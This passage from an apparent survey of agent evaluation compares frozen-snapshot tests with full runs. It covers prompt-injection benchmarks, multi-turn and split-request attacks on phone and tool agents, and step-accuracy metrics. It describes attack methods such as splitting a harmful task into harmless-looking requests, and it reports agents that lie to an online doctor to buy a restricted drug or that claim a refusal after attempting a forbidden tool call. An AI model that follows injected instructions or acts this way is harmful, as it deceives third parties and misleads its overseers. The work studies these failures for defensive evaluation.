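In the decoupled runs, agents often attempted an attack without completing it. A model acting as judge marked whether the agent tried to carry out the planted instruction at any point. The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic trained for computer use tried in 74% of cases, while attacks on it succeeded in 31%. Attacks meant to leak a private file through the forum or the file-sharing site never succeeded against any agent, although GPT-4o attempted 88% of those on the forum. Liao and colleagues attribute this to the number of operations these attacks require. The ten-step limit probably contributed too, so a run that starts midway and stops early can understate the chance that an agent completes the attack.

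*Invisible Ink Threats* (2026) also places agents directly at the injection and allows ten steps, but it counts an attack as successful if the agent shows an intention to follow it, whether or not the agent completes it. An agent that tries to follow the attack and fails is therefore not mistaken for one that resisted. This also means the test comes close to measuring the middle factor alone.

*ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the beginning and end of an attack separately, using eight models on nine simulated websites. In most of the attacks, the agent sees a button or link to a page designed to get the agent to do something the user didn't ask for, such as sending a message or completing a purchase. The researchers recorded a click on the button or link as engagement. They counted the attack as successful only if a program found the harmful change still in place when the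 run ended, so an attack didn't count if the agent noticed the change and undid it.

Agents clicked on malicious pop-ups in 52.4% of runs, but the attacks succeeded in only 17.1%. With banners that warned of some problem on the page, agents engaged in 47.0% of runs and the attacks succeeded in 17.8%. About a third of the attackers' goals need at least ten actions from the starting page, which gives agents many chances to fail or turn back.

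Which model looks more vulnerable can depend on where the test stops. Claude Sonnet 4.5 engaged with 75.8% of pop-ups and GLM-5V-Turbo, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with 63.1%, so a snapshot that scored the click would rank Claude as more vulnerable. But pop-up attacks succeeded 14.0% of the time against Claude and 37.9% against GLM. The three-factor product allows for this kind of reversal, and these results show it in measured agents. The comparison is imperfect because Huang and colleagues used an attacker that adapts to each model, so the two models didn't face identical pop-ups.

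Newer models rarely took even the first step. GPT-6.1 Sol clicked on 5.4% of pop-ups and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 2.3%, so a full run could add little. But when the attacker's text appeared in the user's instruction, attacks succeeded 32.5% of the time against GPT-6.1 Sol and 39.8% against Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with 22.5% against the older Claude. Testing only on frozen pop-up pages would not have revealed this weakness.

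In an earlier benchmark, *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tested web agents on copies of a forum and the code-hosting site GitLab. Attacks at least diverted the agent in up to 86% of cases, but even the best agents often struggled to complete the attacker's goal. The researchers called this "security by incompetence". The term also describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet in RedTeamCUA well, and the results for Opus 4.5 show how quickly that protection can disappear.

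### Where in the run to freeze

An agent can meet an attack in its first tool result or after several harmless ones. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, the study in which attacks on GPT-4o-mini worked less often the later they came, separates the chance of meeting the planted text from the chance of following it:

- At the first position, 0.90 × 0.67 = 0.60
- At the second, 0.35 × 0.57 = 0.20
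- At the third, 0.35 × 0.29 = 0.10

The agent always meets the text in a snapshot, so a snapshot would give a rate of 67% at the first position, compared with 60% in the full run, and 29% at the third, compared with 10%. The snapshot overstates the full-run rate by a factor of one divided by the chance of reaching the position, so a tester who records how often full runs reach each position can correct for it.

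The agent also appears less likely to follow the text later in a run. It did so in 12 of 18 encounters at the first position, four of seven at the second and two of seven at the third, but with so few encounters the differences could easily be chance. In one of the two successes at the third position, the agent had called the poisoned tool first, out of order. If the decline is real, it matters more for the choice of snapshot, because a clean first-turn context would overstate how often an agent follows the same attack later. The study suggests that earlier harmless results anchor the agent in its task, with the caveat that the tasks in which the agent reaches a later position may be different ones.

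The study also tested limits of three, five and seven turns. Attacks at the first position succeeded 60%, 60% and 65% of the time, respectively, and the rates at the second and third positions didn't change. Every task had a planned sequence of only three tools, and many agents stopped sooner, so a higher limit often gave them nothing more to do. The fourth and fifth positions came after the end of the planned work, which is a large part of why attacks there never succeeded. The limit is much more likely to matter in RedTeamCUA, where stealing a file takes many clicks.

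The user's request is also part of the frozen context, and small changes to it can affect the success rate more than the position of the attack does. In RedTeamCUA's decoupled tests, attacks on Operator without checks succeeded 41% of the time when the user gave a general request and 21% when the user described the task in detail. The rate was 1.4% when the user asked the agent to find and report the instructions without carrying them out. Requests were also worded differently in the end-to-end tests, which may account for some of the gap between the two settings.

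### Errors in full-environment tests

A full run can give a wrong result because the environment and scoring programs it relies on can be faulty. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) points out that some benchmarks use pop-ups that stay on the screen after the agent clicks the close button. An agent can correctly decide to close the pop-up, fail repeatedly, and raise the measured attack success rate. A snapshot that scored that decision would be more accurate. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) also reports broken environments, incomplete runs and scoring programs that reject valid solutions.

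RedTeamCUA's reported outcomes have some gaps of this kind. Those for Claude Sonnet 4.5 add up to 47, although its attack success rate of 60% is out of 50. Ten of its runs stopped suddenly, and it's unclear whether the agents had reached the injection or begun to act on it, so the three factors can't be calculated. The outcomes for Opus 4.5 add up to 46, but its rate would be between 76% and 84% however the four missing tasks are counted, so the main finding holds.

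*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) reports a far more serious case from its audit of a benchmark in which agents read emails, files and database entries that may contain planted instructions. The program that ran the tests inserted an attack only if a field describing the attack's location matched one of four fixed phrases. In 39 of the 43 attack cases (91%), the field didn't match. The program ran these cases without their intended attacks and counted them as attack trials, with no warning. The agent faced whatever was already in the shared test environment, so the benchmark repeated one crude attack while appearing to run dozens of varied ones.

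A scoring fault made agents look less safe, although missing attacks should have made them look safer. The program counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, regardless of what the agent did with that tool. If the user asked for a database query and the attacker wanted a different one, an agent that did exactly what the user asked counted as hijacked. Shaw built a corrected version and recorded 258 attack runs with it. The attack success rate for those runs was 21.7% under the faulty rule and 1.2% under a rule that checked what the agent did with the tool.

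The rate changed most for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, falling from 62.8% in the original benchmark to 0% in the corrected one. The model opened the poisoned material in 41 of 43 cases but never followed the instructions in it. Shaw cautions that this doesn't mean the model is safe, because the attacks in the corrected version were subtle and a cruder or better-adapted one might work. The original benchmark had saved only overall percentages, so nobody could have found the missing attacks from its results. With a snapshot, a tester can at least search the saved context for the attack before calling the model.

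## Harmful requests tested on recorded steps, over many turns and on real phones

In most of the attacks described so far, someone other than the user plants the harmful instruction. When the user makes the harmful request, the agent should refuse, but it may refuse at the first call, partway through the task or never. An evaluator who tests for refusal at one point needs to know whether the agent would also refuse in real use.

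Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, gave phone agents the same harmful tasks on recorded steps and on real phones. Phone agents work from screenshots, as computer-use agents do, but tap instead of clicking. The researchers based the tasks on published cases of people breaking laws and regulations through ordinary apps, including harassment, fraud, fake reviews and purchases of restricted goods. The requests are in plain language, with no attempt to trick the model.

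### The same tasks on a recording and on a phone

For each of 144 tasks, the researchers saved the screenshot and the correct action at every step of one successful attempt. In the recorded test, the agent sees the first screenshot and chooses an action. A tap matches if it lands on the right button, and typed text matches if it contains the recorded text. After a match, the agent sees the next recorded screenshot. The test stops at the first mismatch or refusal, and the agent succeeds only if every step matches. The test is therefore a series of snapshots that use recorded screenshots, although the context lists the agent's own past actions.

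On the phone, the agent starts from the home screen and has up to 30 steps. A human reviewer approves each action except the final harmful one, such as pressing "send", which the reviewer blocks but counts as done. Both tests have three outcomes: success, refusal and other failure, which includes straying from the task or wrongly reporting that the task is finished.

Five agents attempted the same 50 tasks on recorded steps and on a real phone, giving 250 pairs of results. In 224 pairs, or 89.6%, the agent either refused both times or neither time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.65. Sun and colleagues conclude that the recordings closely reproduce how agents refuse on a real phone.

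The 89.6% agreement overstates how reliable the recordings are. Two of the five agents, AutoGLM-Phone and GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, never refused anything, so their 100 pairs agree automatically. For the other three, 124 of 150 pairs agree, or 83%.

The published figures imply that most disagreements were cases where an agent refused on the phone but not on the recording. The agents refused 55 times on the phone, and only two sets of whole numbers fit that count together with the published agreement and kappa. Either the agents refused 33 times on the recordings, and 31 of those refusals also happened on the phone, or the figures are 35 and 32. In both cases, agents that refused on a recording nearly always refused on the phone too, but more than 40% of the phone refusals did not happen on the recordings.

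This is probably because the recorded test stops at the first mismatch. For example, if an agent takes a different route at the third step, the test ends before the eighth step, where the agent might have refused.

An even simpler test shows the agent only the home screen and asks for its first action. Across 1,381 tasks, GPT-5.4 refused 37.9% of the time in this test, compared with 76% on the phone. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 4.4% of the time in the test and 14% on the phone, and ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro refused 7.5% and 20%. Sun and colleagues infer that agents often comply at first and refuse partway through.

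The phone tests used only 50 of the 144 tasks, though, and these may have been more obviously harmful than the rest. On the recordings, the three agents refused an average of 17% of all 144 tasks and, by the reconstruction above, 22% or 23% of those 50. On the phone, they refused 37% of the 50. The choice of tasks therefore seems to explain some of the rise, but not most of it.

### Several valid paths and one recording

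The tests disagreed much more about whether the agent completed the task. The three-way outcome differed in 141 of the 250 pairs. In 113 of these, the agent succeeded on the phone but failed on the recording without refusing. A task usually has several valid paths, but the recording contains only one. If the recording opens a shop's page from a search, the test fails an agent that opens the same page from a menu.

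For this reason, Sun and colleagues treat success on the recordings as a conservative lower bound on success on the phone. The recorded rate was no higher than the phone rate for any of the five agents, but it could be far lower. AutoGLM-Phone completed 96% of its tasks on the phone and 30% of the larger recorded set. They also write that the two tests rank the agents in the same order, but the published rates support this only for GPT-5.4, which came last on both. GUI-Owl had the highest success rate on the recorded set, and AutoGLM-Phone had the highest on the phone.

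The most dangerous disagreement would be an agent that refuses on the recording and then completes the task on the phone, because the evaluator would wrongly think it safe. Sun and colleagues report that such cases are rare but don't give a separate count. The reconstructed figures imply at most three, out of 33 or 35 refusals on the recordings. In two other pairs, the agent succeeded on the recording but failed on the phone without refusing, so the recording would overstate the risk.

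A recording also can't show harmful steps that nobody thought to include. In a separate case study, a user told Claude Opus 4.8 to buy a product that required a prescription. The agent made up a medical history without being asked to, got the prescription from an online doctor and paid for the order. A recorded test would at best have marked the lie as a wrong action.

### One request or several turns

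In the phone tests, the agent's context contained the whole harmful request from the start. A user can instead pursue the same aim over several messages. *HAICOSYSTEM* (2024), a simulation of conversations between people and AI agents, suggested that single-turn tests give a biased picture of the risk, although its comparison with multi-turn tests didn't involve tools.

*Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared harmful requests made in one message with the same requests spread over several, using 365 tasks for agents that use files, databases, a browser and other tools. A model rewrote each request as a series of about three messages with the same goal. Six models attempted both versions, and another model judged whether the agent had completed the task, refused or failed for some other reason.

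Attack success rose for every model, by 16 percentage points on average. The rise ranged from 8.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 27.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude completed 45% of the tasks when they came in one message and 72% when they came in several. Its refusals fell from 44% to about 16%, while other failures hardly changed. Almost all of its rise therefore came from refusing less often, and a single-message test would have greatly overstated how often it refuses tasks spread over several messages.

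The size of the effect depends on who splits the request and on which tasks the tester picks. When four security experts split 100 tasks by hand, Claude's completion rate rose from 39% to 93%. The automatic method reached 88% on another 100 tasks, described as a random sample, compared with 72% on the full set. Chance alone is unlikely to explain that gap.

These comparisons also change more than the number of turns. About 70% of the rewritten tasks keep the original aim but have the agent reach it through an added layer that disguises it, and a disguised request might also work in a single message. However, Li and colleagues found that inserting unrelated tasks between the messages made attacks on Claude succeed more often, which suggests that a longer conversation has some effect by itself. Splitting the harmful task into more steps consistently had a larger effect.

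In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) found a less consistent difference across five models. They scored how much of each harmful task the agent carried out, from 0 to 100. A simulated user either sent one request or pursued the goal over up to ten turns, changing its messages when the agent refused. Over several turns, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 16.0 to 32.3 and Qwen3-Next's from 35.1 to 72.7. Gemini 3 Flash's rose only from 45.9 to 50.9, with a margin of error of about six points on each score.

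The multi-turn user could also try up to ten strategies, and the researchers kept the best score. *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that a multi-turn method can look stronger because it has a larger search budget, which could explain part of the rise here. But extra turns and tries are not enough by themselves to raise the score. A multi-turn method designed to extract harmful text from chatbots, with up to five strategies, did worse than the single request on all five models, and Claude scored only 2.2.

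### Harm that no single step shows

If an agent refuses because it recognises harm in its context, testing it on a single recorded step should work well when the harm is visible in that step, but mislead when each step looks like ordinary work. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the clearest evidence for this. The benchmark has 644 attacks of five types on agents in 28 simulated environments. In two of the types, the user is the attacker. In one, the user tries to talk the agent into the harmful task over several turns. In the other, the user splits the task into tool requests that each look harmless and makes them one by one.

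The researchers checked that their tasks were harmful by confirming that GPT-5.1, acting as a monitor, consistently refused them. As an agent, GPT-5.1 carried out 60% of the tasks when the attacker used persuasion and 95% when the attacker split them up. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 27% and 73%. The attacker had up to 20 turns to split a task but only seven to persuade, so some of the difference may come from the extra turns.

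Adding a safety reminder to Claude's instructions cut the success rate of persuasion from 27% to 7%, but that of split tasks only from 73% to 58%. A reminder to look for harm presumably helps less when each request on its own shows little sign of it.

But spreading an attack over several instructions doesn't always help the attacker. Jiang and colleagues also compared one planted instruction with a coordinated series of them, placed in material that the agent read during a legitimate task. The series raised attack success from 2% to 22% for GPT-5.1, but only from 41% to 43% for Gemini 3 Flash. Neither kind of attack ever succeeded against Claude.

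The phone study found a similar pattern even when the agent had the whole request. On the first step, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 32.4% of harassment tasks and 5.9% of false-information tasks. Seed-2.0-Pro refused 11.5% of harassment tasks and 2.8% of fraud tasks. Many of the fraud tasks consist of sending an ordinary-looking message or posting contact details. Other tasks are harmful because of repetition, such as a coordinated flood of complaints about a competitor, where a single complaint may be legitimate. A snapshot of one complaint would be accurate for that complaint but would give little information about the campaign.

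For a split request, then, a tester would need to freeze the context after all the pieces have appeared and include the agent's own earlier replies. The model would still have to put the pieces together. The tester also has to score the combined effect of the pieces, because the last tool request may look harmless on its own.

### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

A model that refuses a visibly harmful request in a frozen test may still act on it as an agent if the test asks for a different kind of output. Researchers had found this by 2024 with a browser agent built on GPT-4o. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports that the agent pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours after people reworded the requests, although the model refused the same requests in chat.

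*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a model's refusals in chat predict its behavior with tools. Five open models received 384 harmful requests, first in plain chat and then with tools for finance, healthcare, education or law. A program checked each tool call against a list of forbidden actions. Of the requests a model had refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe tool call.

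Their published rates also let us work out what happened with the requests that each model had not refused in chat:

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool request, if refused in chat | Unsafe tool request, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

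Every model was less likely to act on a request it had refused in chat, so chat refusals are somewhat predictive. But the difference is small for Qwen, which refused about as often as Llama in chat and acted on more than twice as many of the requests it had refused. Llama's figures are less certain, because the paper gives a much higher unsafe rate for it in a later experiment. Command R looks safest mainly because it seldom uses tools. It made a tool request for only 11% of the harmful tasks, and every one of those requests was unsafe.

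Gupta and colleagues changed the wording of the requests along with the tools. The chat requests didn't mention tools, while the others named the ones to use, so the more direct instruction may explain part of the effect. They also scored only one call, so their results compare two kinds of snapshot.

Models can also recognise harm and go ahead anyway. Sun and colleagues kept the phone agent's instructions and screenshot the same, but asked the model whether each of the 144 tasks was harmful. Qwen3.5-Plus correctly identified 93.1%, yet it had refused only 2.2% of the larger task set at the first step. GUI-Owl identified 68.8% and refused none. Asking about harm draws a model's attention to it, so the models may consider harm less often while working than these figures suggest.

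Even a refusal written during a run with tools can be misleading, because the model may have attempted a forbidden tool request in the same run. Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models with simulated tools that return sensitive data, and compared each model's closing message with its tool requests. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 ended 266 runs with a refusal but had attempted a forbidden tool request in 211 of them (79%). The share was 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the instructions stressed safety, the share ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

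## Step accuracy and whole-task success in screen-operating agents

On real phones, the agents in the previous section often finished tasks that they had failed on recorded steps. Developers of agents that operate phones and computers through the screen have studied such disagreements closely, because they want an easy way to tell whether a new model does its job better. More paired results are therefore available on skill than on any kind of misbehaviour.

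In an offline test, such as the recorded phone test, the model sees recorded screens and names the next action at each step. Step accuracy is the share of its actions that match the recorded ones. The history also comes from the recording, and the test moves on to the next recorded screen even after a mismatch, so each step is a single-call snapshot with a history the model didn't produce.

In an online test, the agent attempts a full task on a working device, and then a program or another model checks whether the agent completed it. Most comparisons below use AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks on a live Android device.

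### Multiplying step scores

The simplest way to get from steps to tasks is to multiply. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the task, its chance of completing a 20-step task is

0.95²⁰ = 0.36

At 99% per step, the chance would be 82%.

Multiplying step accuracy over the length of a task predicts whole-task success quite well as long as the agent stays on the recorded path. In *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled models' answers many times at every step of 419 recorded phone tasks, which averaged 8.2 steps. With Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an open model from Alibaba, they obtained matching answers for 87.8% of the steps, and for every step in 33.7% of the tasks. Raising 87.8% to the power of 8.2 gives 34%. For GUI-Owl-7B, the same calculation gives 20%, and the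 actual figure was 24%.

On live tasks, multiplying step accuracies can underestimate whole-task success by a factor of ten. In *OPENCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a family of agents to operate desktop computers. Their 32-billion-parameter agent had a step accuracy of 79.1% on recorded tasks, which, multiplied over 15 steps, predicts a 3% chance of completing a 15-step task. With a limit of 15 steps, it completed 29.7% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a set of live computer tasks. The recorded and live tasks were different, and some of the live ones need fewer steps, but the predicted success rate is below 10% even for a ten-step task.

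Variation between tasks explains part of the gap. If half of all tasks take two steps and half take 38, the average is still 20, but an agent with 95% step accuracy completes 52% of tasks instead of 36%. Variation in difficulty has a similar effect. The rest comes from what happens on a live device after the agent takes an action that isn't in the recording.

### Recovery, valid alternatives and unfamiliar screens

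On a live device, an agent can often correct a mistake. Suppose one correct action undoes each mistake, as pressing "back" undoes a wrong tap, so that each mistake adds two steps. An agent with 95% step accuracy and 25 steps for a 20-step task can then make two mistakes and still finish, which raises its chance of finishing from 36% to about 89%.

Real agents recover less reliably than that. When Wang and colleagues compared step limits, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 31.2% of tasks with a limit of 15 steps, 43.9% with 50 and 41.5% with 100. Some of the rise between 15 and 50 steps must come from tasks that take more than 15 steps. The researchers found that agents often fail to notice their mistakes and waste the extra steps in loops.

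A second reason for the gap is that valid actions may not match the recording, as in the phone study. Sometimes the recording is wrong. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found errors in roughly 20% of the action types and coordinates in AndroidControl, a widely used set of recorded phone tasks. If those errors are spread evenly, an agent that always acted correctly would have a step accuracy of about 80%. AndroidControl tasks average 5.5 steps, so the agent would match every step in about 29% of them.

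Online success rates can therefore be higher than offline ones. *UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of AndroidControl tasks in which each of 11 models matched every recorded step, and the share of AndroidWorld tasks each completed online. All 11 scored higher online. The paper's own agent, UI-S1-7B, scored 34.0% online and 16.3% on the recordings. AndroidWorld tasks may be easier, but the phone study found the same pattern with identical tasks.

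Unfamiliar screens have the opposite effect. After a wrong tap, the agent may see a screen that no recording contains, and its step accuracy doesn't measure how it will act there. The imitation-learning bound shows how quickly such errors can compound in the worst case. Such compounding may be why AgentCPM-GUI-8B does so much worse online than its offline scores suggest. Its step accuracy on AndroidControl is 69.2%, slightly above UI-S1-7B's 68.2%, and its lead is much larger on a second set of recordings. But it completed only 16.4% of AndroidWorld tasks, less than half as many as UI-S1-7B.

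An average over all steps can also hide a weakness in one step that every task needs. The recorded test in *OPENCUA* requires the agent to declare the task finished at the right point. One model, Aguvis-7B, had an overall step accuracy of 52.4% but never got this step right. On a live device, an agent that doesn't stop when the task is done may undo finished work.

Changes to an agent can move step accuracy and whole-task success in opposite directions. Yang and colleagues trained a small agent with and without written reasoning before each action. Without reasoning, its step accuracy on recorded web tasks was slightly higher, at 43.4% compared with 42.7%, but it completed only 12.2% of AndroidWorld tasks, compared with 25.2%. Its step accuracy on recorded phone tasks was also lower without reasoning, at 48.7% compared with 55.8%, so step accuracy is a better guide to whole-task success when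 the recordings resemble the online tasks.

### A bound on online success

*GUI-Libra* includes a theorem that relates step accuracy to online success. In slightly simplified notation, it is

J ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − η)

The terms are as follows:

- J is the chance that the agent completes a task online.
- H is the maximum number of steps.
- M is the offline score, meaning the agent's average chance of choosing the recorded action in a recorded state.
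- η is its average chance of choosing a different action that is also valid. This makes 1 − M − η the chance of a truly invalid action in a recorded state.
- C measures how far the agent strays from the recordings. For each state and step, it compares how often the agent is in that state online with how common the state is in the recordings, and takes the largest ratio.

The proof assumes that a run can fail only if it contains at least one invalid action. The chance of at least one invalid action is no more than the sum of the chances of one at each of the H steps. At any step, the chance of an invalid action online is at most C times the chance in the recorded states.

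For example, suppose an agent chooses the recorded action 95% of the time, another valid action 4% of the time, and an invalid action 1% of the time. If the states it meets at each step online have the same distribution as the recorded states at that step, it is guaranteed to complete at least 80% of 20-step tasks (1 − 20 × 0.01). A tester who counted the valid alternatives as errors would get an error rate of 5%, and the guaranteed minimum would fall to zero (1 − 20 × 0.05).

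The theorem itself does not guarantee 80% success in this example, because C compares the states at one step with a pool of recorded states from all steps. Yang and colleagues count the agent's history as part of the state, so states from different steps are never the same. In 20-step recordings, each step contributes only a twentieth of the pool, which makes C at least 20 even for an agent that never leaves the recorded path. With C at 20, the bound is 1 − 20 × 20 × 0.01 = −3, which guarantees nothing. The subtracted term grows with the square of the run length, as in the imitation-learning bound. For 20-step tasks, the bound is above zero only if fewer than one action in 400 is invalid.

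The theorem also requires that the agent never reaches a state missing from the recordings, which is unrealistic for a live device. Because the bound does not account for recovery from errors, actual success may be far above it.

It is more useful for explaining when step accuracy can rank agents. If two agents have similar values of C and η, the one with the higher M has the better guarantee. If training makes an agent favour valid actions that aren't in the recording, M falls even though the agent is no worse. If training leads the agent to unfamiliar screens, M may stay the same while online success falls.

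Yang and colleagues therefore recommend KL regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's behaviour close to its starting point during training. To test this, they measured offline and online scores for versions of their models saved at different points in training. The two scores had a correlation of 0.89 with the penalty and 0.63 without it. The published p-values imply about 14 versions in each group, few enough that a difference this large would arise by chance roughly one time in ten. Versions from the same training run also aren't independent, so the result is only weak support for the theory.

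### Semi-online tests

In an ordinary offline test, the history comes from the person who made the recording. A semi-online test still uses recorded screens, but it keeps the model's own output in the history where it can. It works as follows:

1. The model sees the task and the first recorded screen, writes its reasoning and chooses an action.
2. If the action matches the recording, the test adds the model's own reasoning and action to the history and shows the next recorded screen.
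3. If the action doesn't match, the version in *UI-S1* stops. The version by Qu and colleagues puts the recorded action into the history and carries on.

Lu and colleagues score both the share of each task that the model completes before its first mismatch and the share of tasks it completes entirely, then average the two. If a model matches the first four steps of an eight-step task but misses the fifth, it gets 50% on the first measure and 0% on the second. Qu and colleagues score the share of steps that match.

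The model's own history can contain information it needs later. In one AndroidWorld task, the agent must open a picture of a receipt and copy the transactions into a new file in another app. It may write the amounts into its reasoning while the receipt is on the screen. A recorded history lists the taps that opened the picture but not the amounts, so a model tested with that history may fail a step it would get right in a full run.

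Qu and colleagues tested the effect directly by varying how much of GUI-Owl-7B's history came from its own earlier correct answers. The model's step accuracy rose steadily with that share, and its own answers from recent steps helped more than those from early steps. Most of the benefit was on steps the model usually got wrong with the recorded history. On steps it reliably got right with the recorded history, its own history made it slightly less reliable. Across eight models, the average gain in step accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 3.7 percentage points.

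A semi-online history is still cleaner than a real one, because both versions keep the model's output only when it matches the recording. The model never has to continue from its own mistake, so the test can't measure how well it recovers or handles an unfamiliar screen.

### How closely the scores agree

R² is the share of the variation in online scores, from 0 to 1, that a straight-line fit to the offline scores explains. In *UI-S1*, the semi-online score has an R² of 0.934 with AndroidWorld success, while step accuracy has an R² of 0.470 on AndroidControl and 0.398 on a second set of recordings. Lu and colleagues don't state how many models these figures cover.

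Their listed results give a lower R² than the published 0.934, which probably comes from a narrower selection of models. For the 11 models with both scores, the semi-online score has an R² of only 0.57. Nine of these models also have a step accuracy for AndroidControl, and among those nine the semi-online score still does better, with an R² of 0.71 compared with 0.50 for step accuracy. Five of the nine are versions of the same model with different training, so the effective sample is even smaller.

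Qu and colleagues compared six models and found an R² of 0.62 for semi-online step accuracy and 0.48 for ordinary step accuracy. With so few models, leaving out one can remove the semi-online test's advantage. Without the weakest model, R² is 0.65 for semi-online accuracy and 0.67 for ordinary accuracy. The paper also gives two semi-online scores for Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, 57.66 in the data for the correlation and 54.84 elsewhere. With the lower score, the semi-online R² falls to 0.54, and the semi-online test ranks the models no more accurately than the ordinary one. Qu and colleagues describe their test as an approximation that can't replace full online evaluation.

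Ordinary step accuracy can predict whole-task success well when the recordings are good. Yang and colleagues corrected the errors they had found in AndroidControl and tried to run all models online under the same conditions. For the 13 models that have both scores and operated the phone without help from a second model, the R² between step accuracy on the corrected recordings and AndroidWorld success is 0.75.

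| Scores compared with AndroidWorld success | Models | R², ordinary step accuracy | R², semi-online score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, as published | Not stated | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| Lu and colleagues, calculated from listed results | 9 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Qu and colleagues, as published | 6 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Yang and colleagues, calculated from listed results | 13 | 0.75 | Not tested |

The rows cover different models and recordings, so they can't show that correcting the recordings helps more than keeping the model's own history. They do suggest that earlier comparisons found a weak link between step accuracy and whole-task success partly because of faulty recordings and inconsistent online tests.

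Wang and colleagues tried to avoid one of these problems by accepting several valid actions at each step of their recorded desktop tasks. They limited the online test to 15 steps, which leaves agents little room to recover from mistakes, and report that online success then follows a power law, meaning it is proportional to step accuracy raised to a fixed power. Multiplying the accuracies of the individual steps also gives a power law, with the number of steps as the power. The result therefore suggests that multiplication gets the shape of the relationship roughly right, even though it predicts success rates that are far too low.

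Five models appear in both their offline and 15-step online results. A power law fitted to these five has an exponent of about 13, but they fall into two clusters:

| Model | Step accuracy | Online success within 15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 4.4% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 73.1% | 26.0% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 24.3% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 29.7% |

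Step accuracy clearly separates the two general-purpose Qwen models from the three specialised agents. Among the specialised agents, OpenCUA-7B scores higher than OpenAI's agent offline but lower online. A developer choosing between two similar agents would learn little from a two-point difference in step accuracy.

Online scores are also less reliable than they look, since reported results for the same model can differ widely. Qu and colleagues list Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct at 47.6% on AndroidWorld, whereas Yang and colleagues measured 30.4%. Yang's team found that having a model summarise each step raised the score to 39.1%, and they complain that some published results include such additions without making this clear. *UI-S1* reports 22.0% for one model with one prompt and 14.9% with another.

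The scoring can matter just as much when a model does it. On a benchmark that uses live websites, the success rate of Yang's largest agent was 19.3% with one judge model and 36.7% with another. *UItron* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) averages the scores of several judge models in its online tests of popular Chinese phone apps. This evens out disagreements between judges but can't remove a bias they share.

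Results also vary from run to run. Wang's team ran one of their agents 16 times with settings meant to make its output repeatable and almost identical starting conditions. It completed about 20% of tasks in a single run, but 39% of tasks at least once across the 16 runs. If an online score comes from one run of about a hundred tasks, some of its disagreement with the offline score is noise that no offline test could predict.

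### Multiplying milestones

Multiplying success rates is more promising when each rate covers more than one action. In the milestone method, the tester divides a task into stages and prepares the state an agent would be in at the start of each. The agent attempts each stage several times from that state, and the tester multiplies the stages' success rates. These mid-run starts take place in a live environment, and the agent only has to reach the next milestone, so it can correct mistakes and choose its own route within a stage.

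Phuong and colleagues proposed the method in 2024 for tasks that agents almost never complete. If a task has four stages and the agent succeeds at each 10% of the time, multiplying the rates gives a one in 10,000 chance of completing the whole task. A tester would need about 10,000 full runs to expect a single success, but could estimate each stage's rate fairly well from about a hundred shorter runs.

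*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) reanalyses a result from Phuong and colleagues' tests of whether a model could acquire resources and spread copies of itself. One task, "Implement paper", had four milestones. Two early Gemini models each attempted every milestone ten times without guidance, and each failed all 40 attempts. Phuong and colleagues had assumed beforehand that every success rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely at each milestone, independently of the others. From this assumption and the failures, they calculated a 97.5% probability that the chance of completing the whole task in one attempt was below one in 2,700.

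Under the same kind of assumption, 40 failed full runs would only show that the chance of success was below about 8.6%. Showing that it was below one in 2,700 would take roughly 10,000 failed full runs. The milestone method needs only 40 short runs because it assumes that success rates from the prepared states can be multiplied to give the rate for a full run. The result applies to a single attempt, and an agent that tried repeatedly would have a higher chance of success.

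The assumption can fail. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark et al., 2024) reported that the method can underestimate how often agents complete whole tasks, according to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*. This can happen, for example, when an agent finds a route that skips a milestone, or when it follows the planned stages but its choices in one stage affect the next.

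Suppose an agent has to set up a server and then install a program on it. In half of its runs, it chooses a type of server that it handles well, and each stage then succeeds 90% of the time. In the other half, it chooses a type that it handles badly, and each stage succeeds 10% of the time. The first stage succeeds in half of all runs. For the second stage, the tester prepares equal numbers of both types of server, and the agent again succeeds half the time. The milestone estimate is

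0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

In full runs, the agent keeps the server that it chose, so its success rate is

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 41%

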